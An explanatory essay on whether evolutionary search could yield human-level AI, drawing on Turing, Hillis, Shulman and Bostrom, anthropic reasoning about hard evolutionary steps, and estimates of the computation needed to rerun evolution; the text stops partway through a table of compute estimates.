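# Could computers that design computers reach human-level intelligence by evolutionary search?

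## What does it mean to evolve intelligence on a computer?

Evolutionary search is a way of designing things automatically. A computer makes varied copies of candidate designs, scores each one with a test, keeps the better ones and repeats the cycle, often for thousands of generations. People use it to design university timetables, crew schedules and engineering structures. The method imitates natural selection, which produced the human brain without a designer. Some people therefore expect that a large enough search could produce a machine as intelligent as a person. They add that computers already help design the chips and programs used in later computers.

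*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), a paper on what human evolution implies for AI, defines human-level AI as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Software already beats people in many fields, so a machine that meets this standard will probably be far above the human level in some skills by the time its weakest skills reach that level. Forecasters often use other definitions, so their dates do not all refer to the same event.

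### The loop, run by hand

In a problem theorists call OneMax, each candidate can be a string of eight bits, each 0 or 1, and its score is the number of ones. The best candidate is 11111111, which scores 8. The test that scores each candidate is called the fitness function. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) describes OneMax as one of the most common benchmarks in the theory of evolutionary algorithms.

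The population here has four members. In each generation the two best strings survive and become parents of two children. The computer cuts both parents in the middle and swaps the halves (recombination), then flips each bit of each child with a probability of one in eight (mutation). One run might go like this:

| | Strings, with scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 01001010 (3), 11010001 (4), 00100100 (2), 10011011 (5) | 3.5 |
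| Generation 1 | 10011011 (5), 11010001 (4), 11111011 (7), 10000001 (2) | 4.5 |
| Generation 2 | 11111011 (7), 10011011 (5), 11111010 (6), 10011111 (6) | 6.0 |
| Generation 3 | 11111011 (7), 10011111 (6), 11111111 (8), 10011011 (5) | 6.5 |

At the start, 10011011 and 11010001 score highest. The front half of 11010001 and the back half of 10011011 make the child 11011011, which scores 6, more than either parent. A mutation then turns its third bit into a one. The other child, 10010001, loses a one to mutation, scores 2 and leaves no descendants.

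The next parents, 11111011 and 10011011, have identical back halves, so swapping halves changes nothing and both children begin as copies of their parents. All the new variety in generation 2 comes from mutation, which changes the last bit of one child from 1 to 0, giving 11111010, and the sixth bit of the other from 0 to 1, giving 10011111. In the next generation, 10011111 survives a coin toss against 11111010. Its back half then joins the front half of 11111011, no bits flip, and the result is the perfect string.

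The run took ten scorings, and there are 256 possible strings. Most runs would take longer, but the advantage over guessing grows fast with the length of the string. With 100 bits there are about 10<sup>30</sup> strings, far too many to try, but each additional 1 still raises the score, so the score can still guide the search.

The run also had a weakness. At the start, only the worst string, 00100100, had ones in the third and sixth places. When it dropped out, the population lost those ones, and swapping among the survivors could not have restored them, so mutation had to produce both again. Eiben and Schoenauer call the general problem premature convergence in *Evolutionary Computing*, an introduction to the field. The population crowds into a narrow region of possible designs, but scoring all its members takes as much computation as before.

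*First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution* (2015) describes OneMax as an easy hill-climbing task, and as the easiest function with a single best answer for algorithms that vary their candidates by standard mutation alone. Even so, in the model of natural evolution it analyses, a constant-factor change in the product of population size and selection strength turns a fast search into one whose running time grows exponentially.

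### What a candidate can be, and what a score costs

The method needs a way to vary a candidate and a way to score it, but the candidate doesn't have to be a string of bits. Eiben and Schoenauer list vectors of numbers, orderings of items and tree-shaped programs among the standard kinds of candidate. A vector of numbers can hold the connection strengths of a neural network, and a string of bits can record which parts of a circuit connect to each other.

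Scoring designs takes up 99% of the total computation in most real-world problems, according to Eiben and Schoenauer. Copying a design and changing it at random takes almost no time, but finding out whether the change helped means trying the design out, perhaps in a simulation of air flowing over a wing. If one trial takes an hour, a population of 1,000 over 1,000 generations needs a million hours, or 114 years on one machine. A thousand machines running in parallel would finish in six weeks, but the total computation would be the same.

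Evolving intelligence is likely to require a long trial of each design. Shulman and Bostrom think that a fitness function for evolving AI would plausibly have to simulate brain development, learning and cognition, because a brain design can be judged only after the brain has grown and learned something.

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, which older papers write as FLOPS. The Japanese K computer, the most powerful in the world when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, ran at about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, so it performed nearly 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in a full day. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

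### How gradient descent differs

Developers train today's leading AI models by gradient descent instead of evolutionary search. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the computer runs the network on an example, measures the error, and works backwards through the arithmetic to find how a small change in each weight would affect that error. This calculation is called backpropagation, and the resulting list of slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process. *EA4LLM* (2025), which argues for evolutionary training, acknowledges that gradient methods have dominated for decades and puts the computation they need at two to three times that of running the network.

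So gradient descent finds which way to adjust each of those billions of weights, using the compute of a few runs. An evolutionary algorithm gets only one score per run for the whole candidate, with no indication of which weights contributed to it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) draws the same contrast between exact derivatives and the scores of randomly perturbed candidates.

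One family of evolutionary methods, evolution strategies, recovers a direction by averaging. It makes N noisy copies of the weights M, each with its own random noise E<sub>i</sub>, scores every copy, and shifts the weights towards the noise that scored well:

M<sub>new</sub> = M + α · (1/N) · Σ f<sub>i</sub>E<sub>i</sub>

Here f<sub>i</sub> is the score of copy i and α sets the size of the step. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that, under mild conditions and with small enough noise, the expected shift approaches the true gradient as the number of weights grows. They also trained a very small language model from scratch this way, with up to 1,048,576 noisy copies per step. It predicted text somewhat better than a gradient-trained network that saw the same amount of data per step (3.40 bits of error per byte against 3.58), but it took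 around 180 times as many hours of processor time. The comparison is rough because the two networks had different designs and the gradient-trained one used a plain form of gradient descent.

However, evolution works on more kinds of systems than backpropagation does. Backpropagation needs arithmetic in which a small change to a weight makes a small change to the error, but changing one instruction in a computer program may stop it working altogether. Evolution can still search over programs because it needs only a score for each one. It can also adjust a language model that gradient descent has already trained, and Sarkar and colleagues found it competitive with a standard gradient-based method on reasoning tasks. However, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), a later paper, reports that the model can lose abilities it had before.

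### Three different claims

Evolving human-level intelligence on a computer may mean rerunning blind evolution inside a machine, with enough simulated creatures, over enough generations, and with survival and reproduction as the only test. The physicist Stephen Hsu, in Nautilus' *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, describes evolution on Earth as a brute-force search that involved trillions of evolving agents and took billions of years. Whether a rerun is possible depends on how much computation it needs and on how much luck was involved in intelligence evolving on Earth.

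They may instead mean that people could design an evolutionary search that needs far less computation. The designers would choose the tests, leave out biology unrelated to thinking, and steer the variation. Success would then depend on how much computation this saves and on whether anyone can write a fitness function that leads by small steps to general intelligence.

Or they may mean that AI systems could improve their successors by any method that works, evolutionary or not, such as writing better training code or designing faster chips. The statistician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, lists Ray Solomonoff, David Chalmers, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell as other defenders of the idea.

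People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another. The existence of human beings proves that a blind search succeeded once, but not that repeating it is feasible. A program that lays out a chip well is evidence that computers can help make better computers, but it may not use evolution. Even if rerunning blind evolution took too much computation, AI systems could still improve one another by gradient descent.

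Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments. Hans Moravec and Chalmers argue that because evolution produced intelligence, human engineers will probably succeed too, whatever method they use. An argument that evolutionary algorithms in particular will succeed needs the further premise that computers will be fast enough to match the relevant work of natural selection. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution's success shows that such algorithms are one way to produce intelligence, but not whether they are the easiest.

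### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing, the British mathematician, had the idea when electronic computers barely worked. In a 1948 report, published after his death, he described a "genetical or evolutionary search" for combinations of genes, with survival value as the criterion; Langdon quotes the passage in a bibliography of genetic programming. Turing (1950) returned to the idea because of a practical difficulty. He wanted a program that could hold a written conversation well enough to pass for a person, and he guessed that it would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty workers might finish in fifty years if they threw nothing away.

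Turing's quicker method was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. The first child machine could not be expected to be good, so the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection.

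Turing expected this search to go faster than evolution. "The survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages", he wrote, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also need not wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. Both speedups come from the experimenter's intelligence, so Turing was arguing for a designed search. But later in the paper he remarks that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, and it is hard to trace the cause of a weakness in a machine one does not understand.

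Turing also saw that a score conveys little information. If a teacher can only reward and punish, he reasoned, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the total number of rewards and punishments. So he wanted to give the machine orders in a symbolic language as well. He had taught one child machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

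### Hillis and the parallel computer

Danny Hillis, an American computer designer, had better hardware. In 1983 he founded Thinking Machines Corporation to build the Connection Machine, a computer in which many simple processors worked at once. He thought this would help because of how the brain works. Its components are slow, he told Thiel (2016) in *Danny Hillis interview*, so many slow components in parallel must be good enough for tasks such as recognising patterns.

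By 1995 Hillis had lost faith in building a mind piece by piece. Engineers manage complexity by dividing a machine into parts with fixed connections between them, and in *Close to the Singularity* he doubted that the brain divides so neatly. He thought engineering could work in principle, but guessed that it would take three hundred years. His alternative was evolution, which he illustrated with a program that sorts words alphabetically. The computer generates a hundred million random sequences of instructions, runs them all and keeps the 10 percent that come closest to sorting correctly. It then exchanges subroutines among the survivors, introduces a few mutations and repeats the cycle every few milliseconds. The final program sorted perfectly and more efficiently than any he could have written by hand, but he could not say how it worked.

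He moved quickly from this to a much larger claim. Programs of this kind were already helping to make faster computers, he said, and faster computers would run evolution faster still, so the process was "feeding on itself". He expected a fundamental change within a lifetime, perhaps through intelligent machines. His argument combines designed search with the self-improving machine, and the evidence for both is a program that sorts. Sorting has an exact test that takes very little computation, and nobody has a test of that kind for general intelligence.

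Hillis learned from those experiments how a search can fail. In *The two-dimensional landscape of evolution*, recorded in October 2016, he pictures fitness as the height of the ground. A search that only steps uphill will stop on the first small hill, even with a mountain nearby. His sorting programs got stuck this way until he also evolved a population of lists for them to sort. Lists scored well when they exposed a bug, so good but imperfect programs lost their advantage and the search moved on. He says this worked "much better" than evolving the sorting programs alone.

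By that time parallel hardware had succeeded, but with neural networks that learned by training rather than by evolution. Hillis told Thiel that machines thousands of times faster than the largest Connection Machine had made these networks good at recognising faces and telling cats from dogs. People still adjusted the number of layers and other settings by hand, and in *Recreating evolution inside a computer* Hillis wanted evolution to do this instead. He also still believed that one could evolve an intelligence. In *Evolving an intelligence with the use of computers* he estimated that he could now use millions of times more computing power than in his early experiments, and he found it strange that nobody had used such power to try. He did not know whether a factor of a million would be enough. He said he had been wrong by that much before, and "maybe I'm off by a million again".

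## Does human evolution show that it can be done?

People usually justify a belief like Hillis's by pointing out that evolution has already produced human-level intelligence once, on Earth. How much that one success proves depends on how many times evolution failed elsewhere, which is hard to tell from Earth.

### The argument in steps

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and he thought that the intelligent animals on Earth should give engineers the same confidence. The philosopher David Chalmers turned the argument into premises, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. In outline:

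1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Nearly everything in dispute lies inside step 2. Shulman and Bostrom spell out the version that leaves the method open, which they call the *argument from problem difficulty*:

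1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.
3. If intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, then human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers to build.
4. If it is not extremely difficult to build, engineers will probably build it before long.
5. So engineers will probably build human-level AI before long.

Their *argument from evolutionary algorithms* keeps premises 1 and 2 but replaces 3 and 4 with the hardware premise, that computers will soon be fast enough for such a search.

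Premise 3 of the argument from problem difficulty assumes that people search better than evolution. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. Evolution works through small random changes in huge populations, while people have less time but can use theory and foresight. So evolution's success puts an upper limit on how difficult a problem is, and engineers should be able to solve it more easily. Shulman and Bostrom reply that this confidence in engineers needs evidence from outside evolution, such as the record of AI research. Someone confident enough in engineers would not need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even the problems that evolution fails to solve.

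The hardware premise is weak for another reason. Without large savings, the computation that Shulman and Bostrom estimate is far out of reach.

Both arguments need premise 2, that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. If it is false, Earth was lucky, intelligence failed to evolve on a huge number of other planets, and a computer might have to simulate evolution on a huge number of planets to get one success.

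### Only the successes have observers

The reasoning behind Premise 2 works for most traits, but not for intelligence. Shulman uses sonar as a comparison. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth, so finding it is good evidence that it isn't. Finding intelligence on Earth is not evidence of the same kind, because anyone able to consider the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however hard that was.

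Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, there is no such path, and only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life develops it. In either case, every evolved civilisation that studies its past will find that evolution produced it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

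Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, makes the difficulty precise. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than the second. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter applied this to the origin of life, and *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) sets out his reasoning. Given that we exist, the probability that life began on Earth is 1 whether life begins easily or hardly ever, so the fact that it began here favours neither hypothesis.

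Whitmire rejects this step in two papers, from 2023 and 2025, that the same work summarises. Whitmire argues that a fact we already know can still test a theory if we ask how likely the fact was before it happened. By that test, life on Earth was more likely if life begins easily. This argument has force if the evidence is that life began on this particular planet. However, observers would ask the question on whatever planet they evolved, and with enough planets, some observers would evolve somewhere even if the chance on each planet were tiny. The two main theories of such reasoning also disagree about how to describe the evidence.

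### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two theories with a story. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people; if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this, and you learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if chance had picked you from all the observers in your reference class, which is the group of observers you count yourself among. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Heads guarantees a number from 1 to 10, but tails gives you one with a probability of only 10/1000, or 1/100. So the probability of heads rises to

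1 / (1 + 1/100) = 100/101.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your own existence is evidence for hypotheses under which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so under SIA you should think tails a hundred times as likely before you see your room number. The low number is a hundred times as likely on heads as on tails, so the two factors cancel and the odds are even.

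| | Probability of heads before seeing the number | After seeing a low number |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The same reasoning applies to civilisations on planets as to the people in rooms. Under SSA, with evolved civilisations as the reference class, all of them find that evolution produced them, whether intelligence is hard or easy to evolve. The mere fact that we evolved therefore does not support premise 2. Other facts about life on Earth can still be evidence. Shulman and Bostrom imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% of relevantly similar planets or on all of them. Observers don't need echolocation to exist, so finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first.

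The main complaint against SSA is that it does not specify the reference class, and the choice of class can change the answer. If the class in the coin story contains only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, all of them have low numbers whichever way the coin lands, and the probability of heads stays at one half. SSA also leads to conclusions that many people find hard to accept. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, identifies SSA as the common premise of several controversial arguments, including one that people have systematically underestimated the risk of early human extinction. That argument treats your place in the order of human births like the room number, so an early birth favours the hypothesis that few people will follow, just as a low room number favours heads.

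SIA supports premise 2 almost regardless of the evidence. Someone who starts out undecided between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence should conclude that Non-hard Intelligence is 10<sup>1000</sup> times as likely, because there would be that many times as many civilisations like ours if it were true. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

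Two observations limit this support. If intelligence evolved very quickly and reliably, most civilisations would appear early in the lives of their planets, and few would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. Very common intelligence is also hard to reconcile with the fact that nobody has seen any beyond Earth. SIA accounts for this absence by favouring explanations that let observers be common, such as the impossibility of interstellar travel. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as under Hard Intelligence.

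Critics object that SIA settles empirical questions without empirical investigation. Under SIA, anyone who gives any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Those who accept SIA despite this can treat premise 2 as safe. Everyone else has to look for evidence that the selection effect did not guarantee we would find.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

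An observer's own ancestors must have acquired everything that intelligence requires, but other lineages need not have. If a trait evolved independently in several lineages (convergent evolution), it cannot have been extremely hard to evolve from their last common ancestor.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles have, along with memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and their relatives split from our line about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants split from our line about 100 million years ago, and a review that Shulman and Bostrom cite suggests that they are comparable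 to non-human great apes.

Moravec gave such cases great weight. Before anyone knew about clever octopuses, learning, memory and tool use might have been the main obstacle to evolving intelligence. We can now rule out the hypotheses in which getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's takes extraordinary luck, which lowers the total probability that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve.

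However, the luck may have come earlier. Nervous systems evolved only once, and all these animals inherited theirs from the same ancestor. That ancestor may also have had some inconspicuous feature that made brains easy to enlarge and improve. Shulman and Bostrom draw a comparison with eyes, which evolved in many lineages and have very different anatomies. All eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share some regulatory genes, such as PAX6, that the common ancestor already had. If all animal intelligence depends on a similar inherited feature, and that feature took extraordinary luck to evolve, then octopuses, crows and elephants benefited from the same luck as we did.

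The luck may also have come later. A crow's brain might have a design that cannot be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program can beat every human player and still be useless as a starting point for general intelligence. Shulman therefore leaves three possibilities open: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, there is a very hard step between clever animals and people, or the shared ancestor had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend.

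A second human-level species on Earth would be evidence that human-level intelligence evolves easily. The absence of one today is only weak evidence against this, because people have caused mass extinctions and occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) note in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. If they did, Earth may have had two species with human-like intelligence, though closely related ones, until one eliminated the other.

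### Carter's coincidence and Hanson's locks

The dates in the fossil record provide separate evidence. Life on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a technological civilisation, and the brightening sun will make the planet uninhabitable in roughly another billion. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* explains that it is puzzling for these two periods to be of the same order of magnitude, because different processes drive the evolution of life and the ageing of a star.

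Carter considered how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if a planet stayed habitable for as long as necessary. If this average were much shorter than the time planets actually stay habitable, most civilisations would appear early, and we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. The two times could be about equal, but that would be a coincidence, since the average could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude and we know of no reason for them to match. If the average were much longer, most planets would become uninhabitable before intelligence appeared, and on the few where it evolved in time, it would usually appear towards the end of the habitable period. Carter judged this last possibility the most likely, so his argument counts against premise 2.

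He explained the long average by hard steps. A hard step is an innovation that intelligence requires and that is expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with someone who has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. The expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost everybody fails, and you hear only about the successes. In a typical success, the times might be 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks opened faster, but the three hard ones each took about 15 to 20 minutes, despite their very different expected times. If one of the hard locks had an expected time of a million years, its average time in the successful runs would still be a fraction of an hour.

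The arithmetic behind this is short. Suppose that a hard step has a small constant chance λ of happening in any year. The chance that it happens within t years is about λt. For n steps that must happen in order, the chance that all have happened by time t is about

λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>…λ<sub>n</sub> · t<sup>n</sup> / n!

Of the planets that succeed before their habitable period T runs out, the share that have succeeded by time t is (t/T)<sup>n</sup>. The λs cancel, so the timing gives evidence about how many hard steps there were but almost none about how hard each one was.

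Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left and has used about four-fifths of the total. With seven hard steps, 0.8<sup>7</sup> comes to 0.21, so only 21% of successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as Earth did. That is the figure Hanson calculated, and the same formula gives the others:

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|
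| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 12 | 7% |
| 20 | 1% |

Shulman and Bostrom take this to suggest fewer than eight hard steps. The bound is loose, because an outcome with a probability of one in five is not very surprising. Carter first proposed one or two steps, when he thought the biosphere had several billion years left, and raised the number to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). The model provides much stronger evidence against large numbers of steps. With 100 hard steps, only about one successful planet in five billion would succeed as early as ours did. That rules out any history in which evolution repeatedly depended on extraordinary luck for billions of years.

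The model also implies that hard steps are spread fairly evenly over time, so a short period is unlikely to contain several. If intelligence was the last of seven hard steps, the chance that another occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is under 1%. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there was at most one hard step in that period. But one is enough to defeat premise 2, because the probability of a single step can be arbitrarily low, even one in 10<sup>1000</sup>.

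The model does not cover some possible histories. In one that Shulman and Bostrom describe, nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that cannot be scaled up, and they then occupy the niches that a better design would need. Those planets never produce observers. On the lucky planets where a scalable form evolves, evolution would follow an ordinary timetable, so observers could not tell from fossil dates that their planet had been lucky.

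### Is intelligent life rare, or only late?

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) made Carter's argument quantitative by using the dates of four innovations: the origin of life, complex (eukaryotic) cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They fixed the number of steps and estimated how long each takes on average, correcting for the fact that observers see only planets where every step happened in time. Since nobody knows even the order of magnitude of these waiting times, they gave equal prior weight to every order of magnitude from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10<sup>19</sup> years.

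The next table gives the probability, before and after they used the fossil dates, that an Earth-like planet has a better than 1% chance of completing all the steps while it is habitable.

| Steps in the model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.22% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% |

The fossil dates rule out short average waiting times, because a step that normally takes a million years would not have taken a billion, but they can't rule out long ones, because under the selection effect a step that takes 10<sup>15</sup> years on average looks just like one that takes 10<sup>11</sup>. Most of the remaining probability is therefore on waiting times longer than Earth's lifetime, and how much longer depends on the upper limit of the range assumed in advance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept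 this and calculate that, with three steps, one would have to rule out in advance any average waiting time over about 40 billion years to reach even a 10% probability that the chance of intelligence exceeds one in ten.

They find such a limit unrealistic because a step that needs a particular combination of features can take an enormous time. If a step needs several independent yes-or-no features to be right at once, each additional feature doubles the search, and thirty more multiply it by about a billion. This is a good reason to take long waiting times seriously, but it doesn't show that any actual step needed such a combination. Intelligence is rare in their model largely because of how they represent ignorance, and only partly because of the fossils. They acknowledge that adopting SIA would reverse their conclusion.

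New discoveries could also weaken it. A second, independent origin of life would show that the origin of life is not astronomically rare, as more than 40 separate origins of multicellularity have shown for that step. Evidence that a step happened earlier would weaken it less, because even complex cells from 3 billion years ago would not rule out an average waiting time of more than 1,000 billion years.

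Rare intelligent life would be less of a problem for AI because engineers do not have to originate life or invent the complex cell. As Shulman remarks, nobody needs to design multicellularity when we already have computers. If those were the hard steps, intelligent life could be almost absent from the universe even if the path from simple nervous systems to human brains was easy. Premise 2 would then be true of the part of evolution that matters to engineers, though false of evolution as a whole. A blind rerun that began with chemistry would still have to complete every step.

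Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. People regard these as improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues think this appearance could mislead in several ways.

The evidence of other origins may be gone. Plants and algae got their photosynthetic organelles when an ancestor took in a bacterium over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar with a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If these amoebae had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody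 would know that the innovation had happened twice.

Or the first lineage to succeed may have kept others from succeeding. Early photosynthetic bacteria could have outcompeted any later rival whose chemistry was still imperfect. Life may also have destroyed the conditions in which it began, since photosynthesis added oxygen to the air and the first organisms probably needed air without it.

Carter could think of no particular reason why the evolution of intelligence should have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues suggest that a lack of oxygen delayed it. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen for about the first half of Earth's history, until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Judging by the permanent settlements at the highest altitudes, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere has reliably had for only about the past 400 million years. On this account,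 humans appeared late because they could not have lived earlier. Mills and colleagues present their model as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted it. They predict that if their model is right, astronomers will often find oxygen-rich atmospheres on sufficiently old Earth-like planets.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen explanation. They changed their model so that the last two transitions could not begin until the environment allowed them. This made fast evolution more plausible, but the model still assigned over 60% probability to waiting times that would give intelligence less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. A step that happens soon after the environment allows it might be easy, or it might be a hard step that we observe because we live on one of the rare planets where it succeeded.

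The oxygen window tightens the limit on late hard steps. If it opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years, humans appeared about 29% of the way through. By Carter's formula, if evolving intelligence required one hard step within the window, it would appear this early on 29% of the planets where it evolves. With two hard steps the figure would be 8%, and with three about 2%. So if Mills and colleagues are right about oxygen, it is unlikely that the later evolution of brains required a series of improbable steps, though it may have required one. Their account also makes the question partly one of geology, and they concede that a version of the hard-steps model would survive if the rise of oxygen was itself improbable.

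On the last step, they argue that human intelligence differs from that of other animals mostly in degree. They cite a comparative study by Roth and Dicke, which found no higher cognitive ability in humans without precursors in other species. That makes a long series of hard steps near the end less plausible, but the last stretch could still have been hard.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says the criticism has reduced the impact of "grabby aliens", Hanson's model of civilisations that spread through space, which relies on hard steps. But in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues discuss the reassessment by Mills and colleagues and still argue for two exceptionally hard thresholds, the genetic code and symbolic language. Both involve a code that is useless without something to interpret it. Genes specify the molecular machinery that reads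 them, so neither the genetic code nor that machinery could work until the other existed in some form. Prokopenko and colleagues argue that language is similarly circular, and that evolution could reach either threshold only by a narrow route from which small disturbances would divert it.

Prokopenko and colleagues present this as a conjecture supported by a game-theoretic analysis. Their pair of hard steps resembles Carter's original pair, which was the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain. If they are right about language, there is a hard step between clever animals and people, and convergent evolution offers no evidence either way about that step. A blind rerun of evolution would have to get past it unaided, but engineers can give a machine existing languages.

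## How much computation would it take to repeat evolution?

Suppose that rerunning evolution once on one Earth would probably produce intelligence. Whether anyone could carry out the rerun then depends on how much computation it would take. Some researchers have estimated this by counting nervous systems, and others by working out how much computation Earth's sunlight could have powered. Their estimates differ by more than twenty orders of magnitude, but even the lowest is hundreds of millions of times the computation used in the largest training run on record.

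### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom first decide which part of evolution to count. About 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria and other simple cells are alive today, compared with 10<sup>19</sup> insects, so microbes account for by far the most evolutionary trials. But many of those trials went into problems such as the chemistry of the cell's energy supply, which a computer search can skip because computers run on electricity. Shulman and Bostrom therefore start with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. They note that Baum disagrees, arguing that the organisation of the genome, which is older, already gave evolution a useful way of representing designs. If he is right, the count leaves out some of the relevant work.

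The estimate counts neurons rather than animals because scoring a brain design means running it. It gives each of the 10<sup>19</sup> insects the 10<sup>5</sup> neurons of a fruit fly, for a deliberately generous total of 10<sup>24</sup>. A honeybee has nearly a million neurons, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Another factor of ten covers birds, reptiles, mammals and the tiny crustaceans called copepods, bringing the total to 10<sup>25</sup>. People hardly affect the sum, since before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with under 10<sup>18</sup> neurons altogether, or less than one ten-millionth of the total.

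Shulman and Bostrom then squeeze a billion years of evolution into one year of computing, so the simulation must run a billion times faster than life. The rate it needs is

neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × speed-up = 10<sup>25</sup> × c × 10<sup>9</sup>

where c depends on how much detail the model of a neuron includes. The cheapest models treat whole groups of neurons as units. The most expensive divide each neuron into many compartments and calculate the electrical activity in each.

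| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | Rate needed (FLOP/s) | Total for the year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>42</sup> |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10<sup>40</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>47</sup> |
| Neurons with many compartments | 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>50</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

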